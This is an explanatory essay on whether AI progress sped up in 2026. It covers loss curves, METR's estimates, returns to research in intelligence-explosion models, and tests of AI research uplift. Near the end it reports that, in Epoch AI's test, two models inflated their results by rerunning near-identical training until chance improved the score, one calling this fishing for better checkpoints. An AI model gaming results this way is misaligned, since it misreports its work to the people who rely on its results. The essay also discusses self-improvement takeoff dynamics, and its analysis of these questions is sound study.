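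Nostalgebraist's explanation, large-scale reinforcement learning, fits METR's view that non-AI factors contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's guess that AI now causes most of it, although most of METR's reasons for that guess are not public. Large-scale reinforcement learning could raise the rate of progress once and leave it there, while AI that did a growing share of the research should keep raising it.

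### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published the company's record of pretraining loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen code from OpenAI's own software. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that companies use loss to compare their models and agree on safety limits.

OpenAI reports log-perplexity, the logarithm of perplexity. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the models' uncertainty about the next token fell from the equivalent of choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens to 2.5 and then 2.1.

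Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted the data with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. The fit estimates a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break from about a dozen models, so other reasonable fits give quite different answers. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's range for the speedup as four to ten times.

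Some of the change could come from the measurements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's models haven't all split text into tokens the same way, which affects the loss per token unless OpenAI corrected for it. OpenAI also concedes that it had little unseen code to test on. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

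The slow fall in loss before 2026 is as strange as the fast fall that followed. If loss falls roughly as compute^(−0.05), the rule in Qiu and colleagues' example, a drop of 0.022 from a starting loss of 0.9 takes about 1.6 times the effective compute, and a drop of 0.156 takes about 45 times. The industry's training compute has typically grown 4.2-fold a year, and Ho's best guess is that methods improve tenfold a year, so together they would increase effective compute 42-fold a year.

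On these figures, 2026 looks close to normal and the earlier years look very slow. But the right exponent for OpenAI's code could easily be different. With an exponent of −0.1 instead of −0.05, the two results become about 1.3-fold and 7-fold a year. The earlier growth still looks slow, but 2026 no longer stands out as especially fast.

### Two years of work arriving together

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled and then caught up. OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and the company kept adding chips. In about March 2026 it finished a model called Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Larger training runs in the following months could then have used the chips that had built up.

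The loss data fit this account well. Mowshowitz points out that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.5 then scored about the same as GPT-4.5. Some of the early progress in 2026 therefore only brought OpenAI's main models back to a level that GPT-4.5 had already reached.

Comparing the recent rate with a period that includes a stall makes the speedup look larger. The recent rate of 0.156 a year is seven times the rate during that period, but less than three times the average between GPT-3.5 in late 2022 and the model at 0.76. Over those roughly four years, loss fell by 0.23, or about 0.06 a year.

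Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the speed-up is less clear than OpenAI's. One reason may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The companies used different test data, so their losses can't be compared directly, but Anthropic's steadier decline suggests that much of the sharp bend in OpenAI's curve comes from OpenAI's own stall before 2026.

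gw doesn't claim to have proved this explanation, only that it is the one others have to beat. It also doesn't rule out help from AI, which may have made it easier to fix the pretraining problems or combine the delayed improvements. But a backlog can be used up only once. If it caused most of the fall, loss should start falling more slowly when OpenAI runs out of delayed improvements and spare chips.

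### Why loss and test scores disagree

A model's benchmark scores can rise even if its loss hardly changes, because developers measure loss before reinforcement learning, when the model has to predict each token immediately. On many benchmarks, the finished model can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, so a company can raise its scores by teaching it to use those tokens well.

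From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, OpenAI's models became much more capable while their pretraining loss barely improved, because most of the gains came from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models. Kaplan reports the same pattern at Anthropic, where large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised scores on measures such as the ECI but left loss almost unchanged.

In 2026 the measures diverged in the opposite direction. OpenAI's loss started falling much faster, but METR found no matching speed-up in either the ECI or its own METR Capability Index. Techkoll reports that three METR researchers suggested a possible explanation on 5 December. OpenAI's models may have improved at different times in their base predictions and in how well they use extra output, and both kinds of improvement raise benchmark scores.

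As an invented example, suppose OpenAI's models gain 15 points a year on an index. In 2025 all 15 points come from better reasoning, and loss stays flat. In 2026, 10 points come from better pretraining and 5 from better reasoning, so loss falls sharply even though the index rises by the same amount. METR's explanation is still a hypothesis, and METR published it as a research note, which gets less review than its reports.

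The indices may also miss a real acceleration. Researchers choose what counts as one point, and they add harder tests as models improve, so dprkay suspects that such indices may tend to produce straight lines. Tests also run out of hard tasks. Todd estimated that Mythos could complete 40-hour tasks half the time, but the longest task in METR's test took a person 30 hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update covering public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

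Naam claimed in September 2026 that AI progress wasn't accelerating, before METR's report on Anthropic and before either company had published its loss curve. He had also converted Anthropic's score for Mythos to the public ECI scale, and Todd says outside estimates on that scale put the model on the existing trend. Such conversions are easy to get wrong. Todd had heard that Anthropic anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which would have made its scores too high.

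The later data contradict Naam most clearly for Anthropic's models and OpenAI's pretraining. His claim has held up better for the industry as a whole, where METR's estimate is only 1.4 and the indices show no break like the one in OpenAI's pretraining loss. The industry-wide scores are better evidence of whether the whole field is speeding up. Anthropic's scores are more relevant to how AI affects research inside one company, because another company's slower progress could hide that effect in the industry-wide scores.

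### How many more models it would take

The simplest way to separate a jump from a faster trend is to leave out everything before the jump and measure the slope of the models that came afterwards. If Mythos was only a jump, comparable later models should gain about 15 points a year. If the faster trend is real, they should gain about 29, the recent rate in dprkay's charts. The uncertainty in the measured slope is:

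standard error = σ / √(sum of squared time gaps from the average release date)

Suppose σ, the typical random error in one model's score, is 3 points and a comparable model appears every two months. With six models spread over ten months, the estimated rate of improvement has a standard error of about 4.3 points a year. The midpoint between the two predictions is 22 points a year, about 1.6 standard errors from each. Choosing the prediction nearer the estimate would therefore be wrong about one time in twenty.

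A smaller acceleration takes much longer to confirm. If the new rate were 21 points a year, 1.4 times the old rate, the same test would need eleven models and twenty months.

| Random error in each score | To tell 29 points a year from 15 | To tell 21 points a year from 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 4 models over 6 months | 7 models over 12 months |
| 3 points | 6 models over 10 months | 11 models over 20 months |

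These numbers are optimistic because they depend on each model's error being independent and on the benchmarks staying the same. The models also have to be comparable. The slope would be misleadingly steep if six Opus models were catching up with Mythos through distillation, or if each model in a series were much larger than the last. Anthropic could help by publishing scores for models of one size, or by stating the training compute for each model.

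Combining several companies' models would provide data sooner, but it could mix up changes that happened at different times, as nostalgebraist thinks happened in 2024. Fitting each company's trend separately would be better, and would show whether they all become steeper.

Tracking OpenAI's loss may answer the question sooner. overfeed.news reports that OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the recent rate, about a year at the four-year average, and nearly three years at the rate before February 2026. If loss kept falling at the recent rate through 2027, a backlog from 2024 and 2025 would be a poor explanation for the faster decline.

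Even a lasting change of slope could come from a single event, such as the spread of a better training method. For AI to be driving a takeoff, the slope would have to keep increasing. dprkay thinks this may have begun, with progress about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and only recently twice as fast. If Anthropic's rate went from 15 to 29 points a year and then to 45, the second increase would be about as large as the first. Confirming the second increase would take about six more comparable models.

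The timing of each increase would also help identify its cause. When a company's researchers get a much better model, its effect on their work should show up in later models after a delay, which dprkay guesses is three to six months for improvements in pretraining. If progress repeatedly sped up about that long after researchers got better internal models, while hiring and computing power grew at their usual rates, AI would be the most likely cause. The case for self-improvement would be weaker if progress sped up after new chips or large rounds of hiring instead.

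## Whether AI progress can feed on itself

Suppose AI took over all the research at a company that had stopped buying chips. The AI would find better methods, so the same chips could run more AI researchers, which would find further improvements. But each improvement would probably be harder to find than the last. Progress would keep accelerating only if the number of AI researchers grew faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

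The returns to research, r, measure this balance. Published estimates range from 0.8, which would make progress slow down, to about 4, which would make it keep accelerating. All of them come from periods when computing power was growing, so they may be too high for a company with a fixed stock of chips.

### How r decides the outcome

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in their 2025 report for Forethought, begin with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. The next doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The one after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress slows because the number of papers needed triples with each doubling, while the workforce only doubles.

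If each doubling took only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second would take a month and a half, and later ones would be faster still. In theory, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Doublings speed up like this only if each takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

The general result takes a little algebra. Let E be all the research done so far and A the efficiency of the software, and set both to 1 when AI takes over. By the definition of r:

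A = E^r

With the chips fixed, the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to A. Research therefore accumulates at the rate:

dE/dt = c × A = c × E^r

Here c is a constant. Dividing by E gives the growth rate:

growth rate of E = c × E^(r − 1)

If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as research accumulates, and E reaches infinity at time 1 / (c × (r − 1)). If r is exactly 1, E grows exponentially at the constant rate c. If r is below 1, the growth rate keeps falling, though progress never stops.

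The same equation gives the time between doublings. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but there are twice as many researchers to do the work, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 30 days.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Next three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 41, 55 and 74 days |
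| 1 | Same | 30, 30 and 30 days |
| 1.4 | 0.82 times | 25, 20 and 17 days |
| 3 | 0.63 times | 19, 12 and 7.6 days |

If r stayed at 3, infinitely many doublings would fit into 81 days. Physical limits would eventually stop this by pushing r down towards zero, but Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect those limits to lie just above human ability.

Progress could also be fast for a while even if r is below 1. If r were 0.7, efficiency would still rise about 30-fold in the first year. Eth and Davidson very roughly compare this to the yearly improvement in today's leading systems, which also benefit from more chips and spending. Their 30-day starting point is a guess. They estimate that software efficiency currently doubles about every six months, and that a huge new workforce might cut this to a month or two.

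### Why a high rate decides nothing

AI's fast progress doesn't show which row of the table applies, because r also depends on how quickly research effort has grown:

r = doublings of efficiency ÷ doublings of research effort

Imagine two fields that both become four times as efficient every year, which is two doublings. One doubles its research effort each year, so its r is 2 ÷ 1 = 2. The other multiplies its effort by eight, which is three doublings, so its r is 2 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.67.

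The two fields have the same efficiency curve, but they would quickly diverge if AI took over the research in both and the number of chips stopped growing. In one field, progress would speed up, with each doubling of efficiency taking about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the other, it would slow down, with each doubling taking about 1.4 times as long.

A high r alone doesn't produce runaway progress. Davidson has estimated an r of about 7 for computing hardware over its history, and about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, which is close to what Bloom and colleagues' work on chip density implies. These figures may be somewhat too high, but chips never came close to runaway progress because they couldn't replace the people who designed them. The equation applies only once AI can do all the research.

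### Published estimates

Eth and Davidson collect estimates from several fields. All but the last come from Epoch AI.

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Learning games from less data | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The image recognition estimate is the most relevant to modern AI, and its range extends from below 1 to above 1. It measures research effort by the number of researchers in the field, so it would be wrong if their average ability had changed. Epoch AI's preliminary work suggested that r is at least as high for language models.

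The estimate of 4 is much weaker. The median family of algorithms improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the number of programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives 4. But most programmers never try to invent a better algorithm, so job and degree counts may be a poor measure of the effort put into finding one.

Some estimates of r may be too low because they assume slow software progress. Epoch AI's Anson Ho points out that several use the older figure of threefold growth a year, while his own best guess is tenfold. Tenfold growth contains 2.1 times as many doublings as threefold growth, so using his figure would roughly double r if research effort grew at the same rate in both cases.

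Efficiency figures also leave out the new abilities that better software can give AI, and the improvements made after training, which multiply those made during it. Eth and Davidson think each could raise r by up to a factor of two, so their best guess is about 1 to 4. They then reduce it to about 0.5 to 2, because a company with a fixed stock of chips would have fewer resources for experiments. Most of that range points to runaway progress, but the estimate is a judgement based on rough data from other fields, and they say nobody can be confident either way.

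### Gains that came from larger training runs

Scale-dependent improvements can make r look higher than it would be with a fixed stock of chips. Davidson addressed this problem in November 2026, using made-up numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the measured gain is:

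10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^25) ≈ 3

Now suppose the company trains with the 2026 methods but uses only 10^25 FLOP. The 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match this smaller model, so the gain at fixed compute is a factor of 2.5. If research effort had doubled that year, the correction would lower r from about 1.7 to 1.3, which is still high enough for runaway progress.

The correction is small because training compute only tripled between the two models. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, which leaves little time for compute to grow. The correction would be larger for estimates that span many years.

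Ho thinks this problem could be much more serious. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, most of the efficiency gain came from two changes whose benefits grew with scale. Ho argues that existing models of a software intelligence explosion leave out this effect, so they may greatly overstate what research effort can achieve. For example, if efficiency rose tenfold in a year but would have only doubled at fixed compute, the gain at fixed compute is one doubling instead of about 3.3, and an r of 3 would fall to 0.9.

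Davidson and Ho therefore disagree mainly about the size of the correction. Davidson is thinking of companies' internal measurements, which outsiders can't see. Ho relies on Gundlach and colleagues' long extrapolation from small models. Davidson's proposed fixed-compute test would show who is closer.

Even if Ho is right about the past, AI researchers might find improvements that help without larger training runs, such as better training data or better tasks for reinforcement learning. Ho suspects that such improvements are hard to find, since people would otherwise have found more of them already. But he still sees about a 15% chance that software will become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. That would be nearly 17 doublings, or about one every three weeks.

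### Whether more researchers can replace more experiments

Companies also need chips to test ideas. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* says this reliance on computing power might block the feedback loop, as might new ideas becoming harder to find.

Suppose research output depends equally on researchers and experiments:

research per month ∝ √(researchers × experiments)

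If better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, a company with a fixed number of chips can run more experiments. When efficiency quadruples, the company can run four times as many AI researchers and four times as many experiments, so it does four times as much research and the threshold for runaway progress stays at 1.

But if the number of experiments stays the same, quadrupling the researchers only doubles the research. The equation then becomes dE/dt ∝ E^(r/2), so progress runs away only if r is above 2. Under this condition, the estimate of 1.4 for image recognition would imply a slowdown. (Eth and Davidson's final range of 0.5 to 2 already includes a reduction for fixed chips, so the right threshold for that range is still 1.)

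So it matters a lot whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If algorithms improved enough to train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its training compute. AIs doing the research could also design better experiments and stop bad ones early.

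Other results are harder to predict. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, says that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Some ideas, such as training models to reason, work only in large models. If a company has to run every important test on a model nearly as large as its best one, better software will produce better models but won't let the company run more tests.

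Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in 2025, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their results depended on how they counted experiments. In their basic model, extra researchers could make up for a shortage of computing power. When they accounted for experiments getting larger as the leading models do, researchers and computing power each became much less useful without more of the other.

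A company could get better evidence than this historical data by giving some research teams many more AI agents, others more computing power, and others both. If agents alone helped about as much as agents and computing power together, having too little computing power for experiments would be a weak argument against runaway progress. The teams would need comparable projects and several months, since one lucky discovery could easily determine the result of a short experiment.

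### The time it takes to train a successor

The equations assume that software improves continuously. In practice, a company may need months to train the next model, and the AIs doing the research don't become more capable until it's ready.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses "generation time" for the time each round of this loop takes. In theory, progress can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time keeps shrinking towards zero. If every round takes two months, only six fit in a year, however large the gain from each one.

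A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth, but six rounds of improvement in a year could still be enough for a fast takeoff. If each round made AI ten times as efficient, it would be a million times as efficient by the end of the year.

Training runs could also become shorter. Eth and Davidson describe a company that makes training 30 times more efficient. It could use a factor of 3 to shorten a two-month run to about three weeks, and still have a factor of 10 left to improve the model. Repeating this would shorten the next run to about a week. But the company would give up some improvement in each model to get it sooner, and this only works if large efficiency gains keep coming.

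### How strong the loop is now

Naam calculates that the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. As a simple example, suppose that in a self-sustaining loop, each improvement leads to another of the same size. In a loop a fifth as strong, an improvement leads to another a fifth its size, then one a twenty-fifth its size, and so on, for a total of 1.25 times the original improvement. In a loop a tenth as strong, the total is 1.11 times the original.

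If feedback works this way, Naam's figures imply that it adds 11 to 25% to progress. A loop with half the necessary strength would double progress (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). If METR is right that Anthropic has been improving about twice as fast, mostly because of AI, the loop there may have about half the necessary strength, rather than a tenth to a fifth. Naam's calculation came before that estimate and relied mainly on public data from other companies.

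The loop could also strengthen if AI did twice as much of the research, or weaken if problems got harder or chips ran short. In METR (2026), two researchers who study the economics of self-improvement write that the least certain part of the loop is how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models become more capable. They think AI progress could accelerate and then fizzle out for lack of data, computing power or experiments. Or AI might become much better at research without improving as much at other things. They don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also describe the numbers in their model as very loose.

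### From doubled progress to tenfold faster researchers

Cotra starts from METR's finding and works backwards to how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. The calculation has three steps.

Better methods are only one source of AI progress, since companies also use more training compute. Suppose methods and compute each add one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. For progress to double to four units while compute still adds one, methods must add three, which means improving three times as fast. If methods had supplied two thirds of the original progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because some of the acceleration may have other causes.

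The next assumption is that researchers and experiments matter equally, as in the square-root formula above. Making discoveries 2 to 3 times as fast without extra computing power would then require researchers to work 4 to 9 times as fast.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Anthropic's researchers would have to keep getting faster just to maintain the new pace. Allowing for several months of this, Cotra arrives at a speed-up of roughly 10 times, with researchers doing ten days' work in a day. This is more valuable than having ten times as many people, who would get in each other's way.

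The answer depends heavily on the assumption about experiments. Douglas and Verstyuk gave researchers an exponent of 0.8. Using that value instead of 0.5 would lower the 4 to 9 range to between 2.4 and 3.9. An exponent of 0.3 would raise it to between 10 and 39.

METR's estimate is just as important. If the true acceleration were 1.3 instead of 2, which wouldn't surprise METR, researchers would need to work only about 2 to 2.6 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

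Anthropic's staff have informally reported their own speed-up as about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure. But such reports can be far too high, as they seem to have been for Mythos.

If Cotra's figure is right, making researchers ten times faster only doubled the overall pace of AI progress, which weakens the case for runaway progress. By the same method, quadrupling the original pace would take researchers who work 30 to 49 times as fast, or faster still if new ideas get harder to find. Cotra thinks AI's help could grow that quickly, because better models would speed up the work on their successors. A naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether that happens depends on how much each new model adds to researchers' speed, which can't be determined from a single estimate made in October.

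### What eight times as much code is worth

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, based a separate estimate on how much code Anthropic writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024.

Researchers also read, plan, discuss and interpret results, so eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research. Kwa assumes they used to spend half their time coding. In the simplest model, research output depends equally on code and everything else:

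research output ∝ √(code × other work)

If other work stays the same, eight times the code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. The gain is probably not much lower than that, because if extra code were useless without more of the other work, researchers would have stopped writing it long before reaching eight times the old amount. If every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, for example, researchers could use only twice as much code, because they could only double their other work even if coding took no time.

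This reasoning depends on researchers writing code only when it's worth their time. AI often uses more lines than a person would for the same task. In an early-2025 trial, developers using AI wrote about 1.8 times as much code per task, though the estimate was imprecise. Dividing eight by 1.8 to correct for this leaves 4.4 times as much code, which implies a speed-up of 2.1. If half of that code were worthless, the speed-up would fall to about 1.5. People do seem to write more marginal code when it takes almost no effort, and writing it with AI can be more fun.

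Kwa's central estimate is a gain of about 2.5 times from coding help alone, though some colleagues at METR disagree. Under Cotra's assumptions, methods would then improve about 1.6 times as fast (the square root of 2.5), and overall progress would be about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast.

This is hard to reconcile with Cotra's tenfold estimate. AI improved between the spring and October, and it also helps with work other than coding, which could explain some of the difference. But METR's doubling covers the whole year to October 2026, including the months Kwa looked at. Either AI helped a great deal with the rest of the research, the acceleration was smaller than METR estimated, or more of it came from other causes.

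### Testing the help directly

Controlled tests avoid some of these assumptions. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models. Everyone had eight hours to make the same training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

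That is a large gain from changing models. Four similar gains in a row would multiply to more than a tenfold gain. But the pilot covered only one task with a clear score, the kind AI tends to do best. It also can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

Epoch AI tested something closer to full automation by giving Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time each to invent a new training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared the results with a method that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

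On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method slowed training, and adjusting for this lowers the figure to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Owen's full report of the same name (2026) puts Fable 5's gain at 2%.

Both models also inflated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Most methods that people propose bring little gain too, so matching a successful paper is a high standard. A company could run hundreds of attempts and keep the best one, but it would first have to tell real gains from lucky runs, and people would have to check the work if AI couldn't be trusted to report it fairly.

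Newer models, whose training data probably included the human method, still fell short of the original result. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly reconstructing the method from memory. Fable 5.1 stopped trying to reproduce it after several experiments failed. So coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty. However, the test covers a single invention, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than models would have done a year earlier.

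OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of everyday research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

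A 46% success rate doesn't convert directly into a speed-up, because researchers choose which tasks to give AI and can benefit even from failed attempts. As a rough guide, if AI cut 46% of a project's time and left the rest unchanged, the project would go 1.9 times as fast. Going much faster would depend on automating the remaining work.

In an earlier post, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. The November figures suggest that such successes are far from routine. OpenAI also expected overall progress to grow more slowly than its counts of code and experiments, and said people still choose its research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

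Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same data to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Extending METR's chart to September's leading models suggests that they should succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 27 hours. Naam calculates that OpenAI's agents were that reliable only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes, a 133-fold gap. When he compares the same models on both measures, the gap is 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google.

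Part of the gap may come from requiring 80% success. Test designers remove impossible tasks, but researchers sometimes ask for things that can't be done or explain tasks badly. If an agent had no chance at 15% of requests, it would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80%. But an AI that replaced researchers would have to cope with badly explained tasks and recognise impossible ones, so removing them from the data would hide some of the work that still has to be automated. The gap may also be partly due to Naam having little data from Anthropic, whose models may be ahead.
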